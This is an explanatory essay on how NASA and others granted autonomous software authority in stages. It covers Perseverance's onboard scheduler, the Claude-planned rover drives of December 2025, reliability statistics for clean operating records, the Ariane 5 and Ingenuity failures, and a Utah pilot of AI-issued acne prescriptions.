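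The earlier stages took years, even though a wrong choice of rock does little harm. Opportunity had been on Mars for almost six years before it received AEGIS, and Curiosity for three. JPL had to write the software, fit it into very little memory, and find time to test it on a working rover. It also had to deal with the Sun and the laser, where a mistake would have been serious. Wrong choices do little harm only because the safety checks have already ruled out the dangerous ones.

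AEGIS could also bias the results by repeatedly making the same kind of choice. Perseverance's default profile favours pale outcrop, and the team often leaves it in place for long periods. Scientists combine AEGIS's measurements with their own, and some studies on Curiosity have used the larger number of targets to see how the rocks vary along the route. If AEGIS regularly passes over dark or small rocks, these studies could give a misleading picture of the ground even though no single choice was bad. People also have preferences, which are harder to write down. Scientists at least know what AEGIS was set to look for on each run and can allow for it in their analysis.

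## Perseverance: scheduling its own day and following routes planned by AI

Planners had to fix a rover's timetable before they knew how long each activity would take, so the time and power they reserved for AEGIS on Opportunity, and for many other rover activities, sometimes went to waste. Since October 2023, software on Perseverance has adjusted the timetable itself. In December 2025, JPL also used AI models to plan the routes for two drives, but those models ran on Earth, so the rover gained no new authority.

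### Why a fixed timetable wastes the day

Perseverance used to start each activity at a time planners had set. An activity that ran too long would be cut off, so planners reserved more time than they expected it to need. When an activity finished early, the rover often waited for the next one.

Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, explains that Perseverance uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake, so it naps during the day to save energy. Its motors and some instruments also have to warm up before use. Planners had to predict how long this would take, and they predicted cautiously. Records from Curiosity showed that such predictions had left it idle, and waiting uses energy. The problem gets worse as the rover ages because the output of its nuclear generator slowly declines.

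JPL had considered onboard scheduling for earlier rovers. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers proposed both AEGIS and CASPER, the planner from Earth Observing-1, for the older rovers in 2007, but only AEGIS was approved. JPL also considered a scheduler for Curiosity but left it out. Work on Perseverance's scheduler, called On Board Planner, began in 2016.

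### How the scheduler rearranges a day

People send the rover a list of activities, with conditions such as when each may start and which others must come first. The scheduler goes through the list and finds a time for each activity, adding the heating it needs and the times when the rover must be awake. It usually picks the earliest start the conditions allow.

The scheduler runs again whenever the rover wakes up, an activity fails, or an activity ends much earlier or later than expected. It also runs about once an hour while the rover is awake. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports an average of about 16 runs per sol, with a maximum of 55. Between runs, a simpler program checks once a second whether the next activity can start early or has to wait.

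Suppose, with invented numbers, that three activities all take less time than planners reserved, and that the heaters are ready whenever the rover needs them:

| Activity | Time reserved | Time needed | Fixed timetable | With the scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 40 min | 25 min | 10:00–10:25 | 10:00–10:25 |
| Arm work | 60 min | 45 min | 10:40–11:25 | 10:25–11:10 |
| Drive | 120 min | 90 min | 11:40–13:10 | 11:10–12:40 |
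| Sleep | | | From 13:40 | From 12:40 |

The scheduler saves an hour, which the rover can use to sleep or do another activity. If the pictures took 50 minutes instead, the fixed timetable would cut them off at 10:40. The scheduler could let them finish and start the arm work at 10:50, because all the activities share the spare time.

The scheduler is deliberately simple because it shares a slow processor with the rest of the rover's software. Once it has placed an activity, it does not try a different time, so it can leave out another activity that would have fitted if the first had been placed differently. This simplicity should keep each run under 30 seconds.

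It also doesn't look for the schedule that uses the least energy. Starting early can waste energy because the motors are colder in the morning and need more heating. Hazelrig and colleagues therefore taught operators to expect an early start about nine times out of ten, and gave them a tool on the ground that narrows the permitted times to save energy.

### What people still decide

When JPL introduced the scheduler, it assured scientists that they would still decide what each activity contained and when it was allowed to happen. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes planners marking some activities as optional, to run only if enough time and energy remain. The scheduler can drop an activity that no longer fits but cannot add new ones of its own.

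Hazelrig and colleagues explain that there is no time to prepare several versions of a sol, so the rover will not surprise the team by, for example, drilling a rock when they expected it to drive.

Planners may not let the predicted battery charge fall below 40 per cent. This used to limit how long AutoNav drives could last, even though the rover usually had more charge than predicted. Planners can now let the rover use that extra energy by allowing a longer drive, with commands that stop it if the actual charge falls below a limit they set.

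Some hardware does not suit flexible scheduling. Switching the heater for the sample-handling arm on or off puts a load on the arm, which can disturb its force measurements or even damage it. Planners therefore force the rover to stay awake through several activities, although the scheduler would not normally keep it awake.

An activity with a narrow time window may also miss it if heating takes longer than expected. To prevent this, a planning tool adds a dummy activity that starts 20 minutes earlier when a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of leeway. The rover then wakes up and begins heating sooner, which brings back some of the waste the scheduler was meant to remove.

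### From dummy activities to a full sol

As with Earth Observing-1, the schedule could unfold in too many ways to test them all. Reich and Chien's team ran 182 test cases, mostly aimed at single abilities such as waking up, heating, or switching from one plan to the next. They also converted plans that Perseverance had already carried out into the new format and ran those. They had about 500 sols of such plans, so they dropped the formal randomised simulations. The team says those simulations would have been critical if the rover had used the scheduler from landing.

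JPL had hoped to start using the scheduler 90 days after landing. The delay gave the testers much better evidence, but JPL did not delay for that reason. Before landing, engineers had struggled to get even the ordinary planning tools ready.

Some of the safety work was simplifying the software. The team replaced one heating calculation with a table so this step would always finish in a fixed time, then showed that every part of the scheduler must eventually stop. Testing had revealed 59 problems by the February 2025 count, compared with six anomalies in flight.

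Between May and July 2023, JPL let the scheduler control Perseverance on Mars in three tests:

1. It was in control for about half an hour and ran only dummy activities. It started some early or late, stopped others that ran too long, and then handed back control.
2. It also managed heating, sleep and communication, still with dummy activities.
3. It ran real science and engineering work for a full sol.

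In August the operators rehearsed on Earth with a full copy of the rover, planning each simulated sol from the results of the one before. More than 150 people took training courses. Regular use began on 5 October 2023 with a restricted version that could move activities earlier or later but had to keep them in order. A later version could also change the order, extend drives and add optional activities. The last abilities operators wanted were ready by May 2024.

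Several other features remain switched off, including one that would have let activities expand to fill spare time. Waldram says such features were not useful enough to justify the effort of testing them and preparing people to use them.

JPL also changed how it checks each day's plan. Engineers first considered simulating many possible outcomes before sending the plan, but they now simulate only the most likely one and deal with problems as they arise. This check is weaker than it was with a fixed timetable, when one simulation covered roughly the day the rover would actually have. The team accepts the weaker check because its restrictions rule out most of the strange outcomes and because fault protection still works whatever the schedule.

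### A way back to the old timetable

Before the change, the team listed what might make them return to fixed timetables. Much of the list concerned the operators' workload. A ten-hour planning shift was acceptable on the first day, but several single-sol plans in a row that each took eight hours or more would prompt a review. The criterion for heating was much stricter. If "thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly," the team would probably go back to fixed timetables.

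It never had to do so because of an anomaly. By March 2025, Waldram had counted 25 anomalies connected with any part of the new system, about 15 per cent of the mission's total since October 2023. Six involved activities that failed or did not run as planned. Errors in the heating data caused about half of these, and the scheduler's code caused one and contributed to another. The team still uses fixed timetables when the rover is in safe mode, when it receives new flight software, and when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars.

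Hazelrig and colleagues rated the scheduler as riskier than the old method when it was introduced and as equally risky by March 2025, based on judgement rather than calculation. They also admit to weaknesses, including three power models that still gave different results.

Perseverance collected its first sample under the scheduler's control a week after regular use began, although some people had expected sampling to be too complex and risky for the scheduler.

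### How much the rover gained

Shortly before the scheduler entered service, Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that the scheduler could cut the rover's energy use by up to 20 per cent. They also expected some campaigns of driving and arm work to take 25 per cent fewer days.

By 25 September 2025, the scheduler had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96 per cent of the optional activities had run successfully, adding about 7.7 per cent to the number of other activities. This is good evidence that the rover fits in extra work, because planners mark activities as optional when their cautious power model has no room for them. But these figures count a short film of the sky the same as a long measurement.

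A paper found that the scheduler had raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (October 2026). Chien, Francis and Gaines wrote in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (October 2026) that idle time had fallen significantly.

The rover cannot always use the energy it saves. Once the battery is full, the scheduler keeps the computer awake so that the battery does not overcharge, and the spare energy is lost. Optional activities can use some of that energy on the same sol. Chien considers it more valuable that the rover can often skip a sol it would otherwise have spent recharging, and so finish its main work sooner.

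### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

The scheduler can start a drive earlier, but it does not choose where the rover goes. For two drives in December 2025, JPL used Claude, a family of general-purpose AI models from Anthropic, instead of the rover planners to choose the waypoints.

According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used high-resolution orbital images and slope maps to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and then laid out a continuous route with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers supplied data and experience from years of driving. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format JPL had developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

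Engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover that they also use for ordinary drives. They checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions, to look for hazards and confirm that the commands would work with its flight software.

People also changed the route. In one place it passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Ground-level pictures showed the ripples more clearly than orbital ones, and the rover drivers divided that part of the route more finely. Anthropic calls the changes minor and says that Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures.

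This does not quite fit JPL's statements that Claude used the same imagery as human planners and that the route was made without their input. Anthropic's version is more specific and less flattering to its own product, so it is probably more accurate. The missing pictures also matter for safety, because AutoNav cannot recognise dangerous sand itself.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours, averaging about 98 metres an hour, close to the rover's usual speed. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* explains that AutoNav took over between the waypoints. An animation that JPL made from the second drive's data shows the rover comparing possible paths as it went. AutoNav therefore still chose the exact path and could steer around rocks too small to see from orbit.

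### What two drives can show

The drives showed that Claude could produce a usable route in the rover's own command format, and that JPL could fit such routes into its normal checks. Two drives are very little evidence of how often such routes would fail, since a planner whose routes failed half the time would still have a one in four chance of getting both right.

Claude cannot take full credit for even the two successes, because the drivers had corrected the plan and AutoNav could have made up for a poorly placed waypoint. Anthropic does not say what would have happened if JPL had sent the original route unchanged.

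The main benefit would be saving people's time. JPL's engineers predict that using Claude would halve the time needed to plan a route, but any saving depends on how long people spend checking the result. Saving time would help because the team has shrunk. Maimone and colleagues report that the group that drives the rover and operates its arm lost 25 people between September 2024 and December 2025, and that budget cuts allowed it to replace only 40 per cent of them. A smaller team also has fewer people to notice a mistake in a route.

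It is unclear whether JPL has used Claude to plan any drives since those in December. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported in August that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes, but this may refer to the December drives.

JPL could get much better evidence without risking the rover. Planners already prepare a route for every drive, so Claude could plan the same drives from the same pictures while the rover follows the human route. After a few hundred drives, engineers would know how often Claude's routes crossed ground the planners had marked as dangerous, and how much work those routes took to correct.

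## How much a record of successful operation proves

NASA used past success to justify most of the steps described so far, whether the record was two drives or 800 pictures. Statistics can show how much confidence such a record supports as long as the future resembles the past, but for these spacecraft it often didn't.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose software has worked n times without failing. If every attempt has the same chance p of failure, and one attempt does not affect another, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a long clean run unlikely. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they can't reject is the 95 per cent upper bound, which comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

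p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five successes and no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 45 per cent. Software that failed that often would still succeed five times in a row about one time in 20, because 0.55^5 is about 0.05. After n successes and no failures, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Successes in a row | An example of that number | Upper bound on the failure rate |
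|---|---|---|
| 2 | Drives along routes planned by Claude | 78% |
| 5 | Successes JPL required for each of ASE's abilities | 45% |
| 20 | All of ASE's required successes, counted separately | 14% |
| 264 | Tests of Perseverance's position matching | 1.1% |
| 800 | ASE's pictures by early 2005 | 0.4% |

The bound is not an estimate. The real failure rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the record alone can't show that.

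The definition of failure also matters. ASE lost some pictures in its first year, so the last row applies only to failures serious enough to destroy the satellite. Even then, 800 pictures without such a failure are compatible with a rate of one every 267 pictures, which take less than three weeks to collect at 100 pictures a week.

The rows for 5 and 20 successes make ASE look too reliable because they leave out its failures. Two of the eight runs in spring 2004 failed, and the same kind of calculation for those eight runs gives an upper bound of 60 per cent on the failure rate.

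### When the next attempt is different

The formula assumes that the software and its surroundings stay the same, so strictly speaking, an update starts a new record. Engineers can reasonably argue that most of the code has not changed, but new code can disrupt old code. ASE crashed in early 2005 because a new routine damaged the memory of an old one.

New terrain can matter even more. Perseverance's visual odometry failed 21 times in 50 metres on one drive over featureless ground in 2024, according to Maimone and colleagues. If the rover measured its motion about once a metre, the failure rate on that stretch was roughly 250 times the average.

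Operators also choose which cases the software gets, as planners did when they kept AutoNav's routes on suitable ground. A staged programme does this deliberately. JPL first let Field D* help steer on ground without hazards. This was prudent, but success there was weak evidence of how the software would perform on ground with hazards. The more carefully a team orders its steps from easy to hard, the more its early record will overstate the software's later performance.

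Many attempts are also too alike to count separately. A drive of 200 one-metre moves across the same plain is closer to one trial than to 200. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares confidence calculated with and without the assumption that tests are independent. The two figures start out nearly equal. As tests without a failure accumulate, confidence with the assumption approaches certainty, while confidence without it rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. It falls because a very long run of identical results can be a sign that the tests are all repeating one another.

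Finally, the record has to describe failures in enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by stopping a self-driving car for no reason or by missing a real danger. They show that a log which counts failures without separating the two kinds can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to be cautious. A count of rover drives that ended early has the same defect, because it doesn't separate unnecessary stops, which waste a sol, from missed hazards, which can result in the loss of the rover.

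Sometimes nobody can tell whether the software was right. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not prove that it needed to brake. Similarly, when AutoNav steers a rover around a rock, the team never learns what would have happened if the rover had driven over it.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Aircraft controls have to meet a much stricter standard than a science satellite. A typical requirement is a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long testers should expect to wait for one failure at that rate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The wait would be more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with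 10,000 copies running at once.

Fixing bugs as they appear shortens the testing, but not nearly enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required failure rate, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

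Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the returns from testing diminish because testers find and remove the bugs that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Backups are another possible solution. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone.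 ASE's layers of checks had a related weakness, because some of SCL's checks came directly from CASPER's model.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for software that rarely has to act. If it acts only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 16 days. AEGIS is closer to this case than an aircraft's controls are, since it runs at most a few times a sol. But testers also have to decide whether each answer was right, which for AEGIS means having a geologist look at the rock.

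A Mars rover can be less reliable than an airliner, but its record is still too short to show that it is reliable enough. By December 2025 Perseverance had survived 31,857 metres of driving with AutoNav. If each metre counts as a separate trial, the upper bound on the loss rate is one rover every 10.6 kilometres. NASA would like the rover to reach 100 kilometres. If AutoNav steers for three quarters of the remaining distance, the rover would have less than a 2 per cent chance of getting there at that loss rate. The true risk is almost certainly much lower, but engineers' good reasons for thinking so come mostly from the limits on the rover and their knowledge of how it works, rather than from its record.

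Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it a probability of t/(t + s) of running for another s hours without failing. After a clean run of 100 hours, the length of ASE's longest planned test, a program would have an even chance of running for another 100 hours without failing and a one in ten chance of running for another 900.

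Similar reasoning can apply to methods and designs that have worked before. If all n products of a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, AEGIS's success on Opportunity and Curiosity gives it a three-in-four chance of succeeding on Perseverance. JPL could be more confident because it knew much more than this.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the argument almost 20 years later and still thought it valid. Computers had become fast enough to simulate enormous numbers of tests, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation is right. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what anyone could prove, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

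### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to combine an operating record with other evidence, such as code reviews and ground tests. They start with a probability based on this other evidence and update it as the software runs. The starting probability is hard to justify. Researchers at City, University of London have developed a conservative method in which engineers state only what they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else.

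In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use this method to study trust that is extended in stages. They ask how much longer a system can run before the chance of a mishap becomes too high, rather than trying to prove an extremely low failure rate.

Suppose engineers are 82 per cent sure that the software has no dangerous fault. In close to the worst case, the fault that might exist has an even chance of staying hidden for 100 hours, so it has one chance in four of staying hidden for 200. The calculation then goes as follows:

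- The chance of a clean first 100 hours is 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.91.
- The chance of a clean 200 hours is 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.865.
- If the first 100 hours were clean, the chance that the next 100 will be clean is 0.865 / 0.91, or about 95 per cent.

A fault that causes failures more often would probably have shown up already, and one that causes them less often would probably stay hidden for longer. Engineers who started out 50 per cent sure could have the same 95 per cent confidence about only the next 20 hours. After those 20 hours, they could repeat the calculation with the longer record and so extend the operation gradually.

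This gives staged trust a sound mathematical basis, but the result depends heavily on what engineers believed at the start. To be 95 per cent confident that a system will work for 100 times as long as its record, they have to be about 95 per cent sure of it beforehand, so the record adds almost nothing. Perseverance's scheduler went from half an hour of dummy activities to a full sol and then to hundreds of sols, in steps far too large for the flight record to justify. JPL's main evidence came from ground tests, and the tests on Mars were useful for finding any serious mistake in them.

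The method works best for simple systems, because few people would give a complicated program a high chance of having no dangerous faults. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) compares records with and without failures. Software that has never failed might be faultless, so confidence that it will keep working never drops below the probability that it is faultless. Once it has failed, guaranteed confidence falls towards zero as the planned period of operation gets longer.

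In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) try to measure how much a record is worth after conditions change. They imagine a self-driving car that has handled 1,000 winter traffic situations without failing and now has to drive in summer. If the engineers are 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous, the winter record can replace only about 120 summer tests. More winter driving soon stops helping, because the remaining doubt is about whether the two seasons are comparable.

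*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a more extreme example, in which engineers have tested self-driving cars for 69 million miles in one city without a death and are 80 per cent sure that a second city is safer. They would still need much more testing in the second city to show that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers there.

Both calculations start from a belief that the new conditions are probably no worse than the old ones. When Perseverance left the crater floor for steeper and looser ground, JPL had good reason to think conditions were worse, so such an argument could not have justified raising AutoNav's slope limit.

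### Ariane 5, June 1996

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). Part of its guidance system came from Ariane 4, an older rocket that was still flying successfully.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of an independent inquiry. The rocket had two identical units that measured its motion, one active and one in reserve. Before launch, a function in their software worked out which way the rocket was pointing. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its final seconds, the launch team could resume without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers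 kept it, apparently because they preferred not to change software that worked.

The function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold only smaller values. On Ariane 4 the number always fitted. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large. The reserve unit shut down. The active unit, which ran the same software, shut down a twentieth of a second later and sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated this data as real measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a turn that had never happened. The rocket then broke apart.

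Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, after concluding that their values could not get too large. Nobody checked that conclusion against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements.

Ariane 4's record was accurate, but it was almost worthless as evidence about Ariane 5. The number could not reach the limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, so more successful flights would never have revealed the error. Failure was certain on Ariane 5. A ground test with the new trajectory would have exposed the error. The project had planned to include the real units in its full simulations, but it dropped them from the plan in 1992.

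The reserve unit did not help either, because it protected against a broken part, and this was a design error that both units shared. The inquiry found that the programme had assumed software was correct until shown to be faulty, and recommended assuming it was faulty until shown to be correct.

### Ingenuity's last flight, January 2024

Ingenuity was the small helicopter that Perseverance carried to Mars. JPL planned up to five test flights, and the helicopter made 72. People on Earth chose where it should go, but it had to steady itself, measure its motion and land without help. It measured its motion by tracking features on the ground with a downward-pointing camera.

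By January 2024 the Mars helicopter Ingenuity had survived 71 flights, which gives an upper bound of about 4 per cent on the chance of losing it on the next one. But it had reached an area of sand ripples with few features to track, and its previous flight had ended in an early landing. On 18 January the team sent it straight up about 12 metres to check its systems briefly. The team lost contact as it came down. Later pictures showed damaged rotor blades, and the helicopter did not fly again.

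JPL and AeroVironment, which had helped build the helicopter, published the likely cause in December 2024. The camera could not find enough features, so the helicopter misjudged its motion and landed with too much sideways speed. It hit the slope of a ripple hard, tipped, and broke its blades.

Most of the 71 flights had been over ground with more texture, so they were weak evidence about this one. The early landing was better evidence, but no way of acting on it was completely safe, because the helicopter was already standing on the sand and any flight to better ground would have had to start there.

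Perseverance had much the same problem near the crater rim ten months later, but a rover can stop when it can't estimate its speed. A helicopter in flight has to land first, and it needs that estimate most during landing.

Both Ingenuity and Ariane 5 failed when old software met new conditions, but the consequences were very different. Ariane 5 was carrying four scientific satellites, and its first flight was supposed to succeed. Ingenuity was an experiment that had already made 14 times as many flights as planned, and its loss did not harm the rover. Because it was also cheap, it was sensible to keep flying it until something broke.

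### The case for steps and the case for a single approval

The best argument for giving software authority in stages is that real conditions reveal faults that testbeds miss, as they did on Earth Observing-1. Starting with little authority also limits the harm early mistakes can do, and lets operators learn how the software behaves before they depend on it.

A single approval can also be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of approvals that were badly wrong. Strigini (2025) calculates how much a small doubt can raise the risk. Suppose engineers certify that the chance of a mishap is one in 10 million per mission, but there is a 10 per cent chance that their analysis is mistaken and the real figure is one in 100. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.0000001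 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about one in 1,000. That is 10,000 times the certified figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Safe operation under close monitoring gradually reduces that possibility.

Koopman and Wagner (2020) make a related point about cars in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. Traditional safety engineering assumes that the first unit sold is already safe enough and will need no changes, apart from possible recalls. They doubt that anyone can show this for machine learning. They would accept some uncertainty at first if the expected level of safety is good enough and the developer uses feedback to reduce the uncertainty quickly.

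The case for a single approval is strongest when engineers can't recover from a failed first use. They can't try a rocket ascent or a Mars landing in stages and review each one before going further. They have to find faults beforehand, and they can use model checking as well as testing. System tests had missed the type of deadlock that occurred in Remote Agent, but a model checker could find it.

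With a single approval, people also have to set their criteria in advance. When authority grows step by step, each step can look like a small exception to the last. Spirit's planners raised their slip limit because it interrupted too many drives, and JPL put ASE in charge full time without all the usual tests for operational software. Both decisions were defensible, but a team that makes many such decisions can end up with an arrangement it would never have approved all at once.

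Success can also make people careless. Opportunity had crossed so many ripples safely that its planners no longer checked for slip on long blind drives. Single approvals can suffer from the same carelessness, since Ariane 5's reviewers trusted Ariane 4's record, but a proper review at least assigns somebody to ask what has changed.

NASA's software engineering rules, NPR 7150.2D, which took effect in March 2022, require projects to verify and validate reused software to the same standard as new software for its intended use. For safety-critical code, the rules require tests that show how each condition in a decision can affect the result. They also forbid designs in which a single software action could set off a known hazard. The layers of checks on Earth Observing-1 served the same purpose.

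More recent federal guidance combines the two approaches. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Small, time-limited pilot projects can go ahead without meeting all of these requirements. The memorandum covers government use of AI in general, so it does not specify how quickly a spacecraft's authority should grow.

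### The space cases compared

| Case | What people delegated | Cost of an error | Way back | Evidence before wider use | What reset trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Planning and commanding, for a few days | Lost time before an asteroid visit | One command disabled it | Ground tests | A deadlock, after which managers allowed one more short run |
| ASE | Scheduling and commanding observations | Usually a picture, at worst the satellite | A restart restored the old software | Hazard review, ground tests, five successes per ability | Unexplained faults, after which the team set a time limit on its search |
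| AutoNav, Spirit and Opportunity | The path between waypoints | A wasted sol, at worst the rover | Planners could choose another mode for the next drive | Ground tests and earlier drives | The sand ripple in 2005, which led to more slip checks |
| AutoNav, Curiosity | The path between waypoints | The same, plus wheel wear | The same | The older rovers' record and new tests | Wheel damage, after which planners usually chose the path |
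| AutoNav, Perseverance | The path, sometimes for several sols | The same, plus motor wear | The same, but later on drives of several sols | Ground tests, early drives, simulations for steep slopes | Steep ground in 2024, where planners took over for two months |
| AEGIS | Which rock to measure | A few minutes, at worst a damaged instrument | Scientists could choose another rock next sol | On Perseverance, aiming without firing the laser | Bad targets, which led to tighter settings |
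| Perseverance's scheduler | When activities happen | A missed activity or wasted energy | Fixed timetables | Ground tests, three tests on Mars, a rehearsal | Nothing so far has forced a full return |
| Perseverance's position matching | Where the rover is on its map | At worst, driving into a marked hazard | People could correct the position later | 264 earlier stops | Memory errors, which led to repeated runs |
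| Ingenuity | Flying and landing | The helicopter | None in the air | Tests on Earth, then short flights | An early landing, followed by a test hop that ended in the crash |
| Ariane 5 | Steering during launch | The rocket and its satellites | None | Reviews, ground tests and Ariane 4's record | The explosion, which led to 14 recommendations |

In deciding how much authority to give software, projects seem to have considered the harm a mistake could do, and whether it could be undone, more than the length of the software's record. The contrast between AutoNav and AEGIS on Curiosity shows that a longer record did not by itself bring more authority. This was reasonable, because a short record is enough when a mistake would waste only a few minutes, but even a very long one may not be enough when a mistake would destroy the rover.

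The events that reset the teams' trust in the software also had little to do with how many times it had succeeded. Wheel cracks, a sand ripple and steep ground each revealed a condition that the existing record didn't cover. The teams usually added a check or narrowed the conditions of use, and seldom abandoned the software.

Most of the steps were small certifications. ASE had to meet agreed criteria, AEGIS had to pass a review board, and each Field D* test had a defined purpose. These approvals covered less than an ordinary certificate does, and in ASE's early runs they lasted only until the run ended.

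The steps also depended on the older kind of approval. AEGIS relied on the flight software's safety checks and AutoNav on the rover's tilt and motor limits, and engineers had to get these right before either system made its first choice. Ariane 5 had no equivalent limit that could make a guidance failure harmless, so nothing could make up for the missing test.

The two methods therefore have mostly different uses. Before giving a single approval, a team has to establish that the worst outcome is unlikely or that something else will prevent it. Within those limits, the team can use gradual steps to learn how well the software does its job.

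The distinction becomes less clear at the last step, when a team stops asking whether to renew the software's authority. JPL did this when it left ASE running around the clock, and Perseverance's team did it when the scheduler entered regular use. From then on, each program had something close to a one-time certificate, though with far better evidence than most software has before its first use. Perseverance's team had also listed beforehand the conditions under which it would return to fixed timetables. Such a list helps because the first sign of trouble is easy to explain away after months of success.

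## Granting authority in stages to AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions such as searching the web, running code or sending a prescription to a pharmacy. Many agents rely on language models, which learn their behaviour from large amounts of text instead of following rules that engineers wrote. The people who deploy agents still have to decide, as JPL did with ASE and AutoNav, what the software may do without approval and when it may do more. The state of Utah has publicly made such decisions for software that prescribes medicine.

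### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne to adults in Utah. The AI examines pictures of the patient's face along with medical information, then picks from a short list of treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
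2. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself, and a doctor reviews them afterwards each day.
3. From then on, a doctor reviews a sample every week.

The AI works within the same limits at every stage. It may prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, fixed rules called hard stops also block patients or refer them to a doctor if they are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

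The state describes the stages somewhat differently. Two doctors must approve each early prescription, then reviews take place weekly, and finally there are monthly checks of at least 10 per cent. Both versions follow the same pattern, and each stage resembles something the space teams did.

| | Utah's pilot | Closest equivalent in space |
|---|---|---|
| People approve each decision | First 100 patients | In July 2003, people could read ASE's plans before the satellite carried them out |
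| People check every result afterwards | Second stage, covering 500 patients | Scientists could see each rock AEGIS had chosen within a sol or two |
| People check some results | Later patients | ASE's operators moved toward "lights out" operation |
| Envelope | A short list of treatments, and hard stops | Permitted commands, tilt limits and keep-out zones |
| Way back | A serious incident restores full review | A restart restored the satellite's old software |

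Utah's doctors get poorer feedback than the rover teams did. A photograph shows at once whether AEGIS hit a rock, but acne treatments take weeks to work, and a patient whose skin gets worse may simply stop using the cream. So the doctors mostly judge whether they would have prescribed the same treatment as the AI. They presumably work from the same pictures and answers, so both could miss a pregnancy that the patient doesn't mention.

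Another difference is who suffers from a mistake. NASA risked its own spacecraft, while a bad prescription could harm Nolla's patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

### Why 100 patients, and why 500?

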